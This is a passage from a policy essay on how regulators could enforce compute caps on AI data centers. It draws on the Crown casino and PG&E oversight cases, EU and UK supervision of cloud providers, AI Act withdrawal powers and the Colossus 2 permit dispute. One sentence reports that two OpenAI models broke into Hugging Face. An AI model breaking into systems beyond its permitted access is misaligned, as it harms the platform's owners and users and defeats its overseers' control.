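Grid operators could cover for a closed reactor because they had other power plants. When nobody else can supply a service at short notice, a regulator can try operator replacement, which means putting an outside manager or a new owner in charge while the facility keeps running. The FDIC does this with failed banks over a weekend. The Australian state of Victoria and California each prepared to do it to a large company that had repeatedly broken the law. The companies, the casino operator Crown Melbourne and the electric utility Pacific Gas and Electric, have both kept their licenses.

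### A casino operator unfit to hold its license

Crown Melbourne runs Victoria's only casino, inside a complex of hotels, restaurants and cinemas. With about 11,500 staff, it was the state's largest single-site private employer, according to Free Malaysia Today's *Blackstone-owned Crown Resorts found fit to keep Melbourne casino licence* (2024). In February 2021, after a New South Wales inquiry found money laundering at the casino, Victoria appointed the former judge Ray Finkelstein to lead a royal commission, a public inquiry that can compel witnesses.

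Finkelstein reported that October. According to the Royal Commission into the Casino Operator and Licence's *Overview*, Crown had helped rich Chinese customers evade their country's currency controls by passing off up to A$160 million of gambling money as payments for hotel services. It had underpaid its casino tax, hidden how it did so, and had to repay more than A$61.5 million with interest. When the regulator investigated, Crown bullied it and gave it false information. He concluded that Crown was unfit to hold its license.

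The regulator had poor options at that point. It could fine Crown at most A$1 million, which Finkelstein dismissed as inadequate, or suspend or cancel the license. InterGame's *Call for Crown to be stripped of casino licence* reports that Adrian Finanzio, the senior lawyer assisting the inquiry, urged cancellation while acknowledging that it might badly disrupt the city. In an official report in 1983, Xavier Connor had wanted the law to include cancellation but doubted that it would be as effective as it looked, because witnesses had warned him about its effect on tourism and jobs.

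Crown's directors now used the same argument. During the hearings, their lawyers wrote to the responsible minister without sending the inquiry a copy. The lawyers listed about A$700 million in notes, bank debt and letters of credit that might be at risk if Crown lost its license, even temporarily, and said more than 11,000 jobs were in danger. In *The path to suitability*, his chapter on what to do about Crown, Finkelstein called sending this letter the height of chutzpah. He noted that it didn't mention any talks with the lenders. He also thought a profitable casino could always find a buyer, so many staff would keep their jobs. Nobody had tested the forecasts of disaster this way in the HSBC case.

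Finkelstein still advised against canceling the license immediately. The casino would probably close until a manager and then a new operator took over, and nearby businesses would lose customers while the state was recovering from the pandemic. He admitted he couldn't measure this harm. He gave more weight to Crown's chances of reforming, since it had replaced its directors and senior managers. It's hard to know whether he would have been as patient with a casino that employed 200 people.

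The United Workers Union told members that its delegates from the casino had also met members of Parliament to talk about protecting their jobs. A critic quoted in Southbank Local News' *Royal Commission "didn't go hard" enough on Crown* thought the casino had become "too big to fail and too big to regulate."

The New South Wales regulator was stricter with Crown. It kept the gaming floor of the company's new Sydney casino closed until August 2022. The floor had not yet opened, so few people depended on it.

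### The special manager

Victorian law already let the regulator suspend a license and appoint a manager to run the casino. Finkelstein judged this scheme "most likely unworkable" in *The powers of the regulator*, another chapter of his report. The manager had to run the business in his own name, so he would have needed to take over Crown's contracts with thousands of employees and suppliers. Lenders with claims on the gaming equipment could have taken it away, and the manager had no power to sell the equipment to a new operator. The state could make Crown sublet the casino to a successor, but only the area marked on 1993 drawings, and the gaming floor had changed since.

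Finkelstein recommended that a replacement manager act as the old operator's agent, with the power to use the operator's contracts and sell its equipment. Lenders would need the regulator's permission to seize anything the casino used. Parliament has since enacted a similar scheme, including a limit on third parties' rights, as the contents of AustLII's *Casino Control Act 1991* (1991) show. The regulator has not had to use it on Crown.

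Finkelstein preferred a milder arrangement for Crown, in which the company would keep running its daily business while a special manager oversaw it for two years. The manager would have all the rights of a director except a vote. He could attend any board or management meeting, read every record, including confidential legal advice, and order the board to do something or to stop. Disobeying an order would be an offense, and Crown would pay all the costs. Stephen O'Bryan, a former head of the state's anti-corruption agency, took the post. According to Crown Resorts' *Royal Commissions*, he could also investigate anything else he thought necessary.

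### A license that ends unless the regulator saves it

A company normally keeps its license until a regulator makes a case for taking it away, but Victoria reversed this default for Crown. Under Finkelstein's plan, the regulator would have 90 days after the special manager's final report to decide whether it was "clearly satisfied" both that Crown was now fit to run the casino and that letting it keep the license was in the public interest. Otherwise Crown would lose the license automatically. Vixio's *'Disgraceful' Crown Melbourne Leashed After Stay Of Execution* reported that this would happen even if the regulator couldn't reach a decision.

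Reversing the default matters most when a regulator hesitates. Suppose it is equally likely to find the company fit, find it unfit, or reach no decision. The company would lose its license in one of these three cases under the usual rule, but in two under the reversed default, because it would also lose the license if the regulator reached no decision. Lobbyists could no longer protect the company just by causing delay. Delay also hurt Wells Fargo under its growth cap, but only by limiting the bank's growth.

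Finkelstein also tried to block other ways Crown could avoid losing its license. He wanted the regulator to decide from the special manager's reports and the records of the earlier inquiries, without new hearings, and he recommended laws against appeals and claims for damages. Victoria had previously agreed to compensate Crown for certain regulatory changes, but the government removed that obligation, according to Business News Australia's *Royal Commission deems Crown Melbourne too big to fail*.

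The US Congress could copy only part of this, because the Constitution protects property and fair procedure. It would also have to override section 558, which sets the opposite default for renewals.

A reversed default also leaves the decision to people who may fear a closure. Parliament did not define "clearly satisfied." The new regulator, the Victorian Gambling and Casino Control Commission (VGCCC), took the phrase to mean that the evidence must actually persuade its members, and it called fitness a value judgment. Members who feared the consequences of closing the casino might have been easier to persuade that Crown was fit.

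The VGCCC reduced that pressure by planning an orderly handover to another casino operator in case Crown's reforms failed, though Finkelstein expected them to succeed. It made Crown pay for the work. In the regulator's condition, this lowered D, the damage from closure, before anyone had to decide whether to revoke the license.

Investors don't seem to have taken the threat very seriously. In June 2022, about six months into the special manager's term, the American investment firm Blackstone bought the Crown group for A$8.9 billion. It probably wouldn't have paid that much if it had expected to lose the flagship Melbourne casino within two years, even though the group also owned casinos in Perth and Sydney and the Melbourne buildings would have kept some value without the license.

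### The fines and the 2024 decision

Parliament raised the maximum fine from A$1 million to A$100 million, according to VGCCC's *Crown Casino*. The regulator then fined Crown A$80 million for the disguised Chinese payments, A$120 million for two kinds of failure to protect gamblers, A$30 million for its handling of checks and A$20 million for the unpaid tax. In July 2023 a federal court fined Crown another A$450 million for breaches of money-laundering law in Melbourne and Perth.

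Crown changed its behavior, according to the VGCCC's *Decision and Reasons for Decision* (2024). Just after the royal commission, its responses to disciplinary cases still did not suggest that it was fit to hold a license. Later it reported its own breaches and backed its arguments with evidence. Most of its directors now had to be independent of the parent company, and customers had to use a card with preset limits to play the gaming machines. O'Bryan found no sign that the systemic misconduct had continued since his appointment. In March 2024 the VGCCC declared itself clearly satisfied that Crown was fit to hold its license, and Crown kept it.

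The reforms might have come from the threat, the new owner, the fines or O'Bryan's presence in the boardroom, and one case isn't enough to tell which mattered. The reforms were also incomplete. The regulator fined Crown A$2 million for letting people gamble after they had asked to be kept out, though it blamed failed systems and controls rather than deliberate rule-breaking, according to The Nightly's *Crown Resorts fined $2m for letting self-excluded gamblers make bets*. The VGCCC later censured Crown because some customers had used cards linked to accounts that were not in their legal names. Those breaches began in December 2023, three months before the regulator approved the company. In October 2025 it fined Crown another A$100,000, according to VGCCC's *Decision and reasons for decision* (2025).

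These breaches are minor compared with what Finkelstein found. But cancellation was the default only for the decision that followed the special manager's report. If Crown commits serious offenses again, the regulator will have to make its own case for cancelling the license.

### Six steps toward losing a utility's certificate

Pacific Gas and Electric (PG&E) supplies about 16 million people in northern and central California. In 2010 one of its gas pipelines exploded in San Bruno, killing eight people, and in 2016 a federal jury convicted the company of pipeline safety violations and of obstructing the investigation. In November 2018 a worn hook broke on a PG&E power line that was almost a century old. The resulting Camp Fire killed 85 people and destroyed most of the town of Paradise. PG&E pleaded guilty to 84 counts of involuntary manslaughter and was fined only about $3.5 million. The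 company had filed for bankruptcy in January 2019, facing claims from this and earlier fires that might have reached $30 billion.

PG&E kept supplying power throughout its bankruptcy, but it needed approval from the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC) to exit bankruptcy. In May 2020 the CPUC used this leverage to impose a six-step enforcement process. PG&E also had to agree not to dispute the state's authority to ask for a trustee in any later bankruptcy. An agency that licenses data centers would have similar leverage before it issued a license, because the operator would still need its approval.

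The table gives the main triggers from CPUC's *Enhanced Oversight and Enforcement Process*.

| Step | Main triggers | What changes |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Extra reporting | No approved wildfire plan, missed safety targets, or slow progress on safety investments | PG&E writes a correction plan within 20 days and reports on it |
| 2. Oversight of management | Failure of the Step 1 plan; an incident that destroys 1,000 homes or commercial buildings and appears to result from broken rules or imprudent management; poor reliability; an unreported systemic safety problem | More inspections, spot audits and quarterly appearances before the CPUC |
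| 3. Independent monitor | Failure of the Step 2 plan, or loss of a state safety certificate | An outside monitor oversees operations and must certify the plan |
| 4. Chief restructuring officer | Failure of the Step 3 plan; repeated or serious violations that threaten the public; 1,000 buildings lost through willful misconduct or repeated serious violations; three years without the safety certificate | PG&E hires an executive from an outside list, with full responsibility for the plan |
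| 5. Receiver | Failure of the Step 4 plan | A court-appointed receiver runs the company but can't sell it or its assets |
| 6. Review of the operating certificate | The receiver concludes after at least nine months that safe service won't return; 18 months pass without a fix; or the CPUC can't obtain a receiver | The CPUC may add conditions to the certificate or revoke it |

PG&E normally moves through the steps in order, though the CPUC can skip some if the trigger for a later step occurs. PG&E can exit any step before the last. To end a receivership, for example, it would have to correct the original problem and then comply for 18 months.

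The CPUC has used only Step 1. Its president, Marybel Batjer, opened an investigation with a letter to PG&E in November 2020 (Batjer, 2020). Five months later, the CPUC placed PG&E in Step 1 because the company had not cleared enough trees along its most dangerous power lines. It released PG&E in December 2022, after the company completed the required corrections, according to the CPUC's *Enhanced Oversight and Enforcement of PG&E*. Extra reporting therefore helped fix a specific problem in about 20 months.

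In August 2021 Batjer ordered a CPUC review of missed inspections and other safety incidents to see whether PG&E should advance to a later step, T&D World reported. That summer a tree touching a PG&E line had also started the Dixie Fire, which destroyed more than 1,300 structures. Only homes and commercial buildings count toward the 1,000 needed to trigger Step 2, so sheds and barns are excluded. PG&E stayed in Step 1.

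### What the owners lost, and who really ran the company

Replacing an operator may leave its owners with most of their money. James Packer's company held 37% of Crown and had a harmful influence on it, so Finkelstein wanted to force it to sell down to less than 5%. But one of his reasons against suspending Crown's license was that the share price would fall before Packer's company could sell. Blackstone eventually paid Packer's company about A$3.3 billion for its shares. Blackstone's first offer, in March 2021, was A$11.85 a share, and it paid A$13.10 after the royal commission had found Crown unfit. At least A$600 million of Crown's A$700 million in fines came after the sale, though Blackstone presumably allowed for some of that in its price.

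Finkelstein knew the danger from an English case about three London gaming clubs. After the authorities canceled the clubs' licenses, the owners sold the clubs, and the new owners asked to keep operating. The Court of Appeal agreed that a change of ownership was relevant, but warned that letting owners run a club disgracefully, take the profits and then sell to someone respectable would "seriously devalue the sanction of cancellation."

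Other owners have lost most of the value of their shares. PG&E's shares fell from about $70 in 2017 to about $9 when it left bankruptcy, mainly because of the fire claims. In October 2022 New South Wales suspended Star Entertainment's Sydney casino license and put an outside manager in charge while the casino stayed open. Star's shares fell from A$3.80 in September 2021 to A$0.13 in October 2026, when a court fined it A$260 million, according to Xinhua's *Australian casino giant hit with 183 million USD fine for money laundering* (2026). An expensive new casino in Brisbane contributed to the losses.

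Star also needed a A$300 million rescue in 2025. If a regulator takes too much from an operator, there may be no money left for reforms, which the VGCCC had worried about at Crown. The victims of PG&E's fires had a similar problem because they received about half of their $13.5 billion settlement in PG&E shares. Anything that hurt shareholders would also have reduced the victims' compensation.

Another objection is that an outside manager has to rely on the people already there. O'Bryan could give orders to Crown's board, but Crown's own staff ran the casino. A receiver at PG&E would need its existing engineers and line crews. William Alsup, the federal judge who supervised PG&E's five years of criminal probation with a monitor's help, admitted in January 2022 that he had failed to rehabilitate the company.

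This objection is stronger for PG&E than for Crown. No manager could quickly repair PG&E's huge, aging network. Crown's directors and executives had made or tolerated its worst decisions, and the company could replace them within months. A training run above a compute cap would usually need approval from senior managers, so a data center would be closer to Crown in that respect.

Neither case proves that a regulator would revoke a license. Ayres and Braithwaite might reply that a threat works best when it doesn't have to be carried out. That is plausible for Crown, which faced a deadline and knew that the regulator was preparing for another operator.

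It is less convincing for PG&E, because each further step in the process normally needs another vote by the CPUC. Regulators said they hoped the process would never reach revocation, and PG&E's chief executive said of the oversight, "we welcome it," according to Utility Dive. The last step provides only for new conditions or revocation, although KTVU's *California intensifies PG&E oversight for tree trimming failures* described it as a state takeover. A separate California law, passed in 2020, would let a nonprofit corporation take over PG&E's service.

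### An outside manager at a data center

A licensing agency could fairly easily appoint a similar special manager for a data center. The manager would need access to the usage records and a veto over large training runs, but would not have to run the site. Unlike a suspended site, the data center would keep serving customers and earning money.

However, two years is a long probation for chips that lose value so fast. If the $30 billion site in the earlier example lost its license after two years, the owner would lose only the $18 billion it was still worth. With the same fine and an even chance of detection, the chance of revocation needed to deter the violation would rise from 13% to about 22%. With a six-month probation, it would be only about 14%.

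Whether someone else could run the site depends on who broke the rules. At Abilene, Oracle owns the chips and OpenAI uses them. If OpenAI exceeded the cap, Oracle could keep operating the machines and rent them to other customers. If Oracle was at fault, another cloud company might operate them for OpenAI. A company that owns the chips, runs the site and develops the models is harder to replace, since most qualified candidates are its competitors.

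The manager would also need Finkelstein's changes to the casino law. The law would make the manager the operator's agent, so that the manager could keep using the operator's contracts for electricity, network connections and software, and it would bar lenders from removing the chips. The license should also list everything a successor would need, including cooling plants and power equipment outside the main building. The agency should update the list whenever the site grows, or it might find, as Victoria did, that its plans describe an older facility.

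Model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, create a problem that casinos don't have. A developer that controls the weights can run the model on other suitable machines, so replacing the operator of one site would not stop the developer from using it elsewhere. A manager given control of the chips would still need the weights, the software and any encryption keys to serve the developer's customers. A developer facing punishment could threaten to withhold these, and if it did, a hospital using the model would lose service even though the machines were still on.

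A license could require developers to leave a working copy of their models for existing customers during a transition. But this would give more people access to files that competitors and foreign governments want to steal. Giving a manager O'Bryan's right to inspect every record would be dangerous if it included copying a model worth billions. A safer rule would let the manager start and stop an encrypted model without seeing its weights. Customer data would also need protection. Existing privacy agreements could continue if the manager acted as the operator's agent. Customers should also have time to retrieve or delete their data before any sale.

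Specialist staff may be the hardest part to keep. Engineers who can keep thousands of AI chips working together could find plenty of other employers, whereas a card dealer who left Crown could not find another casino in Victoria. Some engineers are paid partly in shares, which would lose value as soon as the license was in doubt. The agency could make the operator pay retention bonuses, as Victoria made Crown pay for the special manager. Even if many engineers left, those who stayed would probably find it easier to keep finished models running than to train new ones, which would be acceptable to an agency enforcing a compute cap.

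## What European and British law can do to a cloud provider

If an operator lost control of a data center, the most likely replacement would be one of the big cloud providers, which rent out computing power over the internet. Neither the EU nor Britain licenses these companies the way it licenses banks. But banks now run payments and keep records on cloud providers' machines, so financial supervisors have gained some power over the providers. In the EU, supervisors can inspect a provider, impose daily penalties if it doesn't cooperate and, as a last resort, order banks to stop using it.

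### The EU's list of critical providers

The Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), an EU law that has applied since January 2025, is meant to keep financial firms working when their technology fails. Most of it covers the firms themselves, but it also lets the EU's banking, insurance and securities markets authorities name certain suppliers as critical and supervise them directly, according to Reuters' *Amazon, Google named by EU among 'critical' tech providers for finance industry* (2025).

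The authorities named the first 19 critical third-party providers (CTPPs) in November 2025. ESMA's *List of designated CTPPs* (2025) includes the European subsidiaries of Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud, Microsoft and Oracle. It also includes Equinix and InterXion, which own data centers and rent out space in them. Seyfferth (2026) reported in December, in *EU-Aufseher erwarten direkte Finanzaufsicht für KI-Firmen*, that European supervisors expect to oversee AI companies directly under DORA as well.

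Before designating a provider as critical, the authorities assessed how much financial firms relied on it for important work and how easily they could replace it, according to ESMA's *The European Supervisory Authorities designate critical ICT third-party providers* (2025). Designation therefore means that officials expect serious damage if the service stops. They began collecting evidence about D, the damage from closure, before any dispute, though they didn't put a figure on it. American officials deciding what to do about HSBC had no such assessment.

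One DORA rule works a little like a license. Financial firms may use a critical provider based outside the EU only if it sets up an EU subsidiary within 12 months of being designated critical. If the provider misses the deadline, firms can no longer use it, and no official has to decide on a ban. Victoria used a similar default for Crown's casino license. The largest cloud companies already had European subsidiaries, so the rule required little change from them.

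### Inspection, recommendations and publicity

DORA (available on EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database) assigns each critical provider a Lead Overseer, one of the three authorities. The overseer can demand documents, summon managers to explain them, enter business premises, and seal rooms or records during an inspection. It normally gives notice of an inspection but can arrive unannounced if a warning would defeat the purpose.

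Outside the EU, the overseer can inspect only if the provider consents and the host country's authorities don't object. Otherwise, the overseer has to work from the documents it has. A provider could therefore keep inspectors out of the American data centers that some of its European services depend on. Risk managers have also questioned how far Dora's third-party list extends to the United States (Clancy and Pielichata, 2026, *Risk managers question US reach of Dora third-party list*).

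Within three months of an investigation, the overseer issues recommendations, which might concern encryption, software updates or a risky subcontractor. Before it issues them, the provider gets 30 days to show how they would affect the provider's customers outside finance. The recommendations aren't binding, but the provider has 60 days after receiving them to say that it will follow them or explain why it won't.

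If the provider doesn't answer, or its explanation is inadequate, the overseer must publish its name and what it failed to do. But the overseer must not publish this if doing so could seriously endanger financial markets or would do disproportionate damage to those involved, an exception that is easier to invoke for larger providers.

### A penalty of $10 million a day

Under DORA, the overseer must impose daily penalties on a provider that withholds information, obstructs an inspection or won't report what it has done about the overseer's recommendations. It can't impose them on a provider for rejecting a recommendation. Before any penalty, the provider gets at least 30 days to comply and a chance to comment on the findings.

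The daily penalty is at most 1% of the provider's average daily worldwide turnover in the previous business year, for up to six months. A firm with annual turnover of $365 billion takes in $1 billion a day, so it would pay up to $10 million a day. Over 182 days, it would pay up to $1.82 billion, about half a percent of its annual turnover.

In the year to June 2025, Microsoft kept about 36% of its revenue as net profit. At that margin, the firm with $365 billion in annual revenue would earn about $132 billion a year, and the maximum penalty would equal five days' profit. Even at a 10% margin, it would equal only 18 days' profit. The maximum is also less than the $2 billion that the company in the earlier example could gain by breaking a compute cap. If an inspection would reveal such a violation, a company would lose less money by obstructing the inspection for six months and paying the penalty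 than by giving up the gain.

The true maximum may be much lower, because DORA bases the penalty on the critical provider's turnover, and the list names subsidiaries of the four American cloud companies. If the relevant subsidiary had a tenth of the group's turnover, the firm would pay at most $1 million a day, or $182 million over six months. The overseer could presumably make a new request after that, but the provider would again get time to comply and a hearing.

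### Ordering the banks to leave

As a last step under DORA, supervisors can order a bank or other financial firm to suspend some or all of its use of a critical provider's service until the risks in the overseer's recommendations are addressed. If necessary, they can order the firm to end the contract. The provider's machines stay on and its other customers keep their service.

The provider could still lose a lot of money. If EU financial firms accounted for 2% of the provider's $365 billion turnover, losing them all would cost it $7.3 billion a year in revenue, four times the maximum penalty. But the banks would have to do the work of moving, even though the provider refused the recommendations. Supervisors must therefore consider whether leaving would endanger a bank's business.

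Under DORA, a bank's contract for an important service must also include a transition period in which the provider keeps running the service while the bank moves elsewhere or builds its own system. This lowers D in advance, as living wills were supposed to do for banks. It also slows the punishment, because the provider keeps earning money from the bank until the move is complete.

It's doubtful that many banks could leave at once. Britain's competition authority found in July 2025 that Amazon and Microsoft each took 30 to 40% of British spending on basic cloud computing, and that fewer than 1% of customers switched provider in a year. The authority also found technical and commercial barriers to leaving, though some customers may have stayed because they were satisfied.

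The EU's Data Act, which began to apply in September 2025, limits how long a provider may take to move a departing customer. After a notice period of up to two months, the provider normally has 30 days to complete the move, or up to seven months if it shows that 30 days is technically impossible. A lawful move could therefore take nine months including notice, three months longer than the daily penalties can last, and a bank might need more time to rebuild and test its software.

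An exit plan that works for one bank might also fail if dozens of banks use it at the same time, because they would compete for the same engineers and for space at the same two or three rival cloud providers.

A sudden interruption would be worse. On October 20, 2025, a fault at Amazon's data centers in Northern Virginia disrupted services around the world for about 15 hours, and customers of several British banks had trouble using their accounts. Morrison Foerster's *UK Announces List of First Critical Third Parties* cites a cloud outage that month as evidence of how much British finance depends on a few suppliers. Outside suppliers caused a third of the technology failures covered in the first annual report under DORA (Walker, 2026, *Third parties cause third of ICT failures, Dora report shows*).

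The outage was unplanned, so it did more damage than an exit with months of notice would. But it is a reasonable guide to what would happen if a government shut a large cloud site overnight. A fault in Virginia affected British customers, so a regulator can't assume that a closure would hurt only people nearby.

No single authority can order all of Europe's banks to leave a cloud provider. The European Central Bank supervises the euro area's largest banks, and national or other specialized authorities supervise most other financial firms. If they disagree about a provider, the Lead Overseer can only send them a confidential, non-binding opinion. A provider can keep much of its business without persuading all of them, but it can't end the matter by winning over one government, as an operator in the United States might by winning over the White House.

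There appear to have been no daily penalties so far, and no orders to stop using a critical provider. The overseer normally has to announce every penalty, so a large one would be hard to miss. But the first designations are only a year old, and a single dispute over recommendations could take most of a year.

### Britain's power to ban a provider

British regulators can act against the provider itself, under powers that Parliament added to the *Financial Services and Markets Act 2000* in 2023. The Treasury decides which suppliers are "critical third parties," and the Bank of England, its Prudential Regulation Authority and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) oversee them together. The system has been in force since January 1, 2025, but a supplier has no duties until the Treasury designates it, as Financier Worldwide's *Understanding the UK's new third party oversight regime* explains.

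The Treasury took another 18 months to designate any firms. UK financial regulators began overseeing Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud, Microsoft and Oracle, again through subsidiaries, on July 13, 2026, according to the FCA's *UK financial regulators to begin overseeing Critical Third Parties announced by Treasury*. In November the Treasury added BlackRock, Bloomberg and three payment or financial technology firms, bringing the total to nine (Wraight 2026, *Treasury designates BlackRock, Bloomberg and three more firms as critical third parties*). A parliamentary committee had urged it to designate the major AI providers as well by the end of 2026, but OpenAI and Anthropic are not among the nine.

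A regulator can direct a critical third party to do something or stop doing it, with immediate effect if necessary. *Get ready principles based regulation is coming to some tech firms*, by the law firm Linklaters, notes that this power applies to the company's entire business. The Treasury has described the oversight more narrowly, as covering only specific services important to the whole financial system. No court has yet had to settle the difference.

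If a provider obeys a direction meant to protect financial stability, its customers can't win damages from it for doing so, unless it acted in bad faith or violated human rights law. A data center law could copy this protection, because an owner told to stop a training run might otherwise argue that stopping would break its contract with the AI developer renting the machines.

Britain has no equivalent of DORA's daily penalties, as the trade publication A-Team Insight points out. Regulators can publicly censure a provider that breaks the rules, put conditions on its services, forbid it to serve financial firms, or forbid the firms to use it. The provider can challenge any of these before a tribunal.

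Section 312R, *Disciplinary measures*, allows a ban only if it "will not threaten the stability of, or confidence in, the UK financial system." The Treasury can designate a provider only if it thinks a disruption to the provider's services could threaten that stability or confidence. Cutting off all of a cloud provider's banks at once would almost certainly fail the test in section 312R. In terms of the regulator's condition, Parliament has forbidden a ban, the harshest penalty, whenever D is very large, whatever H and R are.

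The same section also allows a milder ban. A regulator can forbid a provider to sign new contracts with financial firms while letting existing customers stay, or it can restrict only one service. A ban on new contracts would work much like Wells Fargo's growth cap and would be much easier to reconcile with financial stability than a full ban.

A data center law with Britain's stability test would give operators another reason to make themselves indispensable, because the law would rule out closing an indispensable site. Parliament's caution is understandable for a supplier with a poor backup system, since a ban could cause the disruption that the rules are meant to prevent. It makes less sense for a site whose operator is deliberately exceeding a compute cap, because leaving the site open might do more harm than a financial crisis.

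British regulators don't appear to have punished any of the nine companies. They have had at most five months to do so, and in *Critical Third Parties (CTPs)* the Bank of England promises a "pragmatic" approach that keeps burdens on the providers low. The Bank also mentions an agreement to cooperate with the EU authorities, which may help when both deal with the same American company.

### Withdrawing a model from Europe

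The EU's AI Act covers the developers of AI models, wherever their chips are. Its rules for general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots, have applied since August 2, 2025. The European Commission, the EU's executive, has been able to enforce them since August 2, 2026. It can demand documents, evaluate a model and require the developer to fix problems.

The harshest measure is in the European Commission's *Article 93*, which lets the Commission ask a developer to restrict a model's availability, withdraw it or recall it. The Commission's AI Office can hold talks with the developer first. Although the measure is worded as a "request," a developer that refuses can be fined up to 3% of annual worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to Mishcon de Reya's *Article 101 Fines for Providers of General-Purpose AI Models*. The fine applies only if the developer broke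 the rules intentionally or negligently.

For a developer with $365 billion in turnover, the maximum fine is about $11 billion, which is a month's profit at Microsoft's profit margin and six times the most it could pay under DORA. If the developer could gain $2 billion from a violation, an 18% chance of the full fine would deter it. But turnover is a poor measure of what a young AI company could gain by building a more powerful model. A developer with $10 billion in turnover would risk only $300 million, so even a certain fine would not deter it from seeking the same $2 billion gain.

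Withdrawing a model should do less damage than closing the data center that runs it. The owner of the chips could use them to run something else, and many customers could switch to a competitor's model, perhaps at the same cloud company. Some would have to test and adjust their products first. A withdrawal can also happen quickly, as it did when a US order took two of Anthropic's models offline in June 2026.

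The Commission's AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on August 24, according to Mätzler in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. In July, OpenAI had confirmed that two of its models had broken into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. 高 (2026) reports in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* that Brando Benifei, who had led the European Parliament's work on the AI Act, complained that the EU had learned of the break-in from a company blog post. By November the Commission was questioning both OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents, according to Uuk (2026) in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*.

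As of early December 2026, the Commission doesn't appear to have fined a developer of a general-purpose model or made one withdraw its model. Staffing may be part of the reason. The unit that evaluates models had 36 people when the Commission's enforcement powers took effect (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*), and it has to check models from some of the richest companies in the world, most of which train them outside Europe.

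The Commission's powers would also be an awkward way to enforce a compute cap, because Article 93 deals with a model's availability on the European market. A developer could withdraw a model from Europe, keep selling it elsewhere and use the same data center to train a larger one. To stop that training run, a regulator would need authority over the site or over the company's conduct in the country where it operates.

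## Colossus 2 and the Texas permit pause: enforcement against AI data centers

American states already control some of what a large data center needs, through permits for construction, water and power plants. In 2026, Mississippi let dozens of gas turbines power Colossus 2 in Memphis without air permits, and the federal government went to court to protect the turbines from a private lawsuit. Texas, by contrast, suspended 17 construction permits for data centers that autumn and resumed its reviews in November.

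### How Colossus 2 got its turbines

*Powering Data Centers and the Permitting Problem* (Coleman, 2026) explains that some developers build their own power plants rather than wait for the electric grid to catch up with their demand. xAI, which makes the chatbot Grok, did this for Colossus 2. SpaceX bought xAI in early 2026, and the company is now called SpaceXAI. In July 2025, an xAI subsidiary bought land in Southaven, Mississippi, about a mile from the data center but across the state line.

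NAACP's *Complaint* (2026), which opened the lawsuit, includes the company's correspondence with the state. On July 25 a vice president told Mississippi's environmental agency about the planned turbines and said he thought the rules allowed them without a permit. Four days later the agency agreed, provided that each turbine stayed on a trailer, which in the agency's view made it "mobile," and left within 12 months. The first three arrived on August 1. By early January there were 27, together able to generate 495 megawatts.

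A twelve-month exemption for temporary equipment can cover much of the period in which a data center makes its money, because chips age so fast, though twelve months is a short time in the life of a power plant.

The permit would have made a real difference to the neighbors, who include nine schools within three miles. According to the complaint, the 27 turbines could emit roughly 1,700 tons a year of nitrogen oxides, which help form smog. That is nearly seven times the level at which federal law requires a new plant to get a special permit and install the best available pollution controls. Mississippi later issued a permit for a different, permanent plant on the same land, with 41 turbines and 1,200 megawatts. That plant may emit only 423 tons a year, about a tenth as much per megawatt as the unpermitted turbines could.

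The company had done something similar at Colossus 1. According to the complaint, it had up to 35 turbines there before it obtained a permit for a different set. At a public meeting, the same vice president reportedly said that the company would be "copying and pasting" what it had done. If the allegation is true, SpaceXAI had learned that it could build before applying for a permit.

The NAACP, a US civil rights organization with members who live near the plant, notified the company, the state and the federal Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) in February 2026 that it intended to sue. The Clean Air Act requires 60 days' notice for some claims, which gives the authorities time to bring their own case. Neither the state nor the EPA did, and the NAACP sued on the sixtieth day, April 14. It asked the court to stop the turbines until they had permits and proper controls, and to impose fines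 payable to the US Treasury. On May 6 it also asked for a preliminary injunction to stop the turbines while the case went on.

SpaceXAI responded by adding turbines. The NAACP counted 57 in June (Mississippi Free Press, 2026), and emails from regulators showed 59 by mid-July (Stanciuc, 2026, *xAI is running 59 unpermitted gas turbines, twice what it has admitted*). At the end of July, the company agreed with the state to remove all of its temporary turbines, which by then numbered 69 (Nguyen, 2026, *SpaceXAI to remove 69 temporary turbines at Southaven facility by 2027*).

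### The Justice Department tries to end the case

On June 15, in the same month that a US order took two of Anthropic's models offline, the Justice Department asked to join the case against SpaceXAI and have it dismissed. *The United States' Motion for Intervention and Dismissal* (2026) argued that the lawsuit "threatens American national, economic, and energy security" because it would cut off power to AI that supports military operations.

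The motion relied on a declaration by Cameron Stanley, the Defense Department's chief digital and AI officer, who called Grok's continued operation "a matter of paramount national security." He said that Grok, working through a military command system called Maven, had helped American forces strike 2,000 targets within 96 hours in the war with Iran. He also said Grok was one of four leading models able to support national security work, and one of three suitable for critical missions on secret networks.

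This is strong evidence that the military uses Grok, but weaker evidence that it needs these turbines. In a passage that ESG Dive quotes, Stanley said SpaceXAI used Colossus 2 "to train and upgrade its Grok models." He also said that without power the company would lose capacity to develop better ones. Closing a training site delays the next model but leaves existing ones running elsewhere. Stanley warned about too little reserve computing and described the capacity to run models as a strategic tool in its own right, but most of the damage he described was to future versions of Grok. He said the military also had other models it could use, but that the government version of Grok had features none of them offered.

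Mississippi's governor, Tate Reeves, supplied a letter saying that a shutdown would cause "an immediate and substantial disruption to the State's economy" and calling the project the largest private investment in Mississippi's history. As in the HSBC and Crown cases, the forecasts came from people who wanted the business to stay open, and neither the governor nor the Defense Department seems to have put a figure on the damage.

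The Justice Department also argued that the court shouldn't examine its reasons. The Clean Air Act lets the federal government intervene in a private suit "at any time." The department says this includes a right to end the suit, because the Constitution gives the president the power to enforce federal law. If courts accepted this, an administration could protect any data center from such a suit without proving that anyone depended on it.

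The department opposed fines as firmly as it opposed a shutdown. Its security argument doesn't explain its opposition to fines very well, because a fine would leave the turbines running and move money from SpaceXAI to the Treasury, doing almost none of the damage that Stanley and Reeves described. In Becker's terms, b is close to zero. The department's broader claim, that federal policy favors more AI and more energy, is also an argument against fines, but it would apply to nearly any penalty against nearly any AI company.

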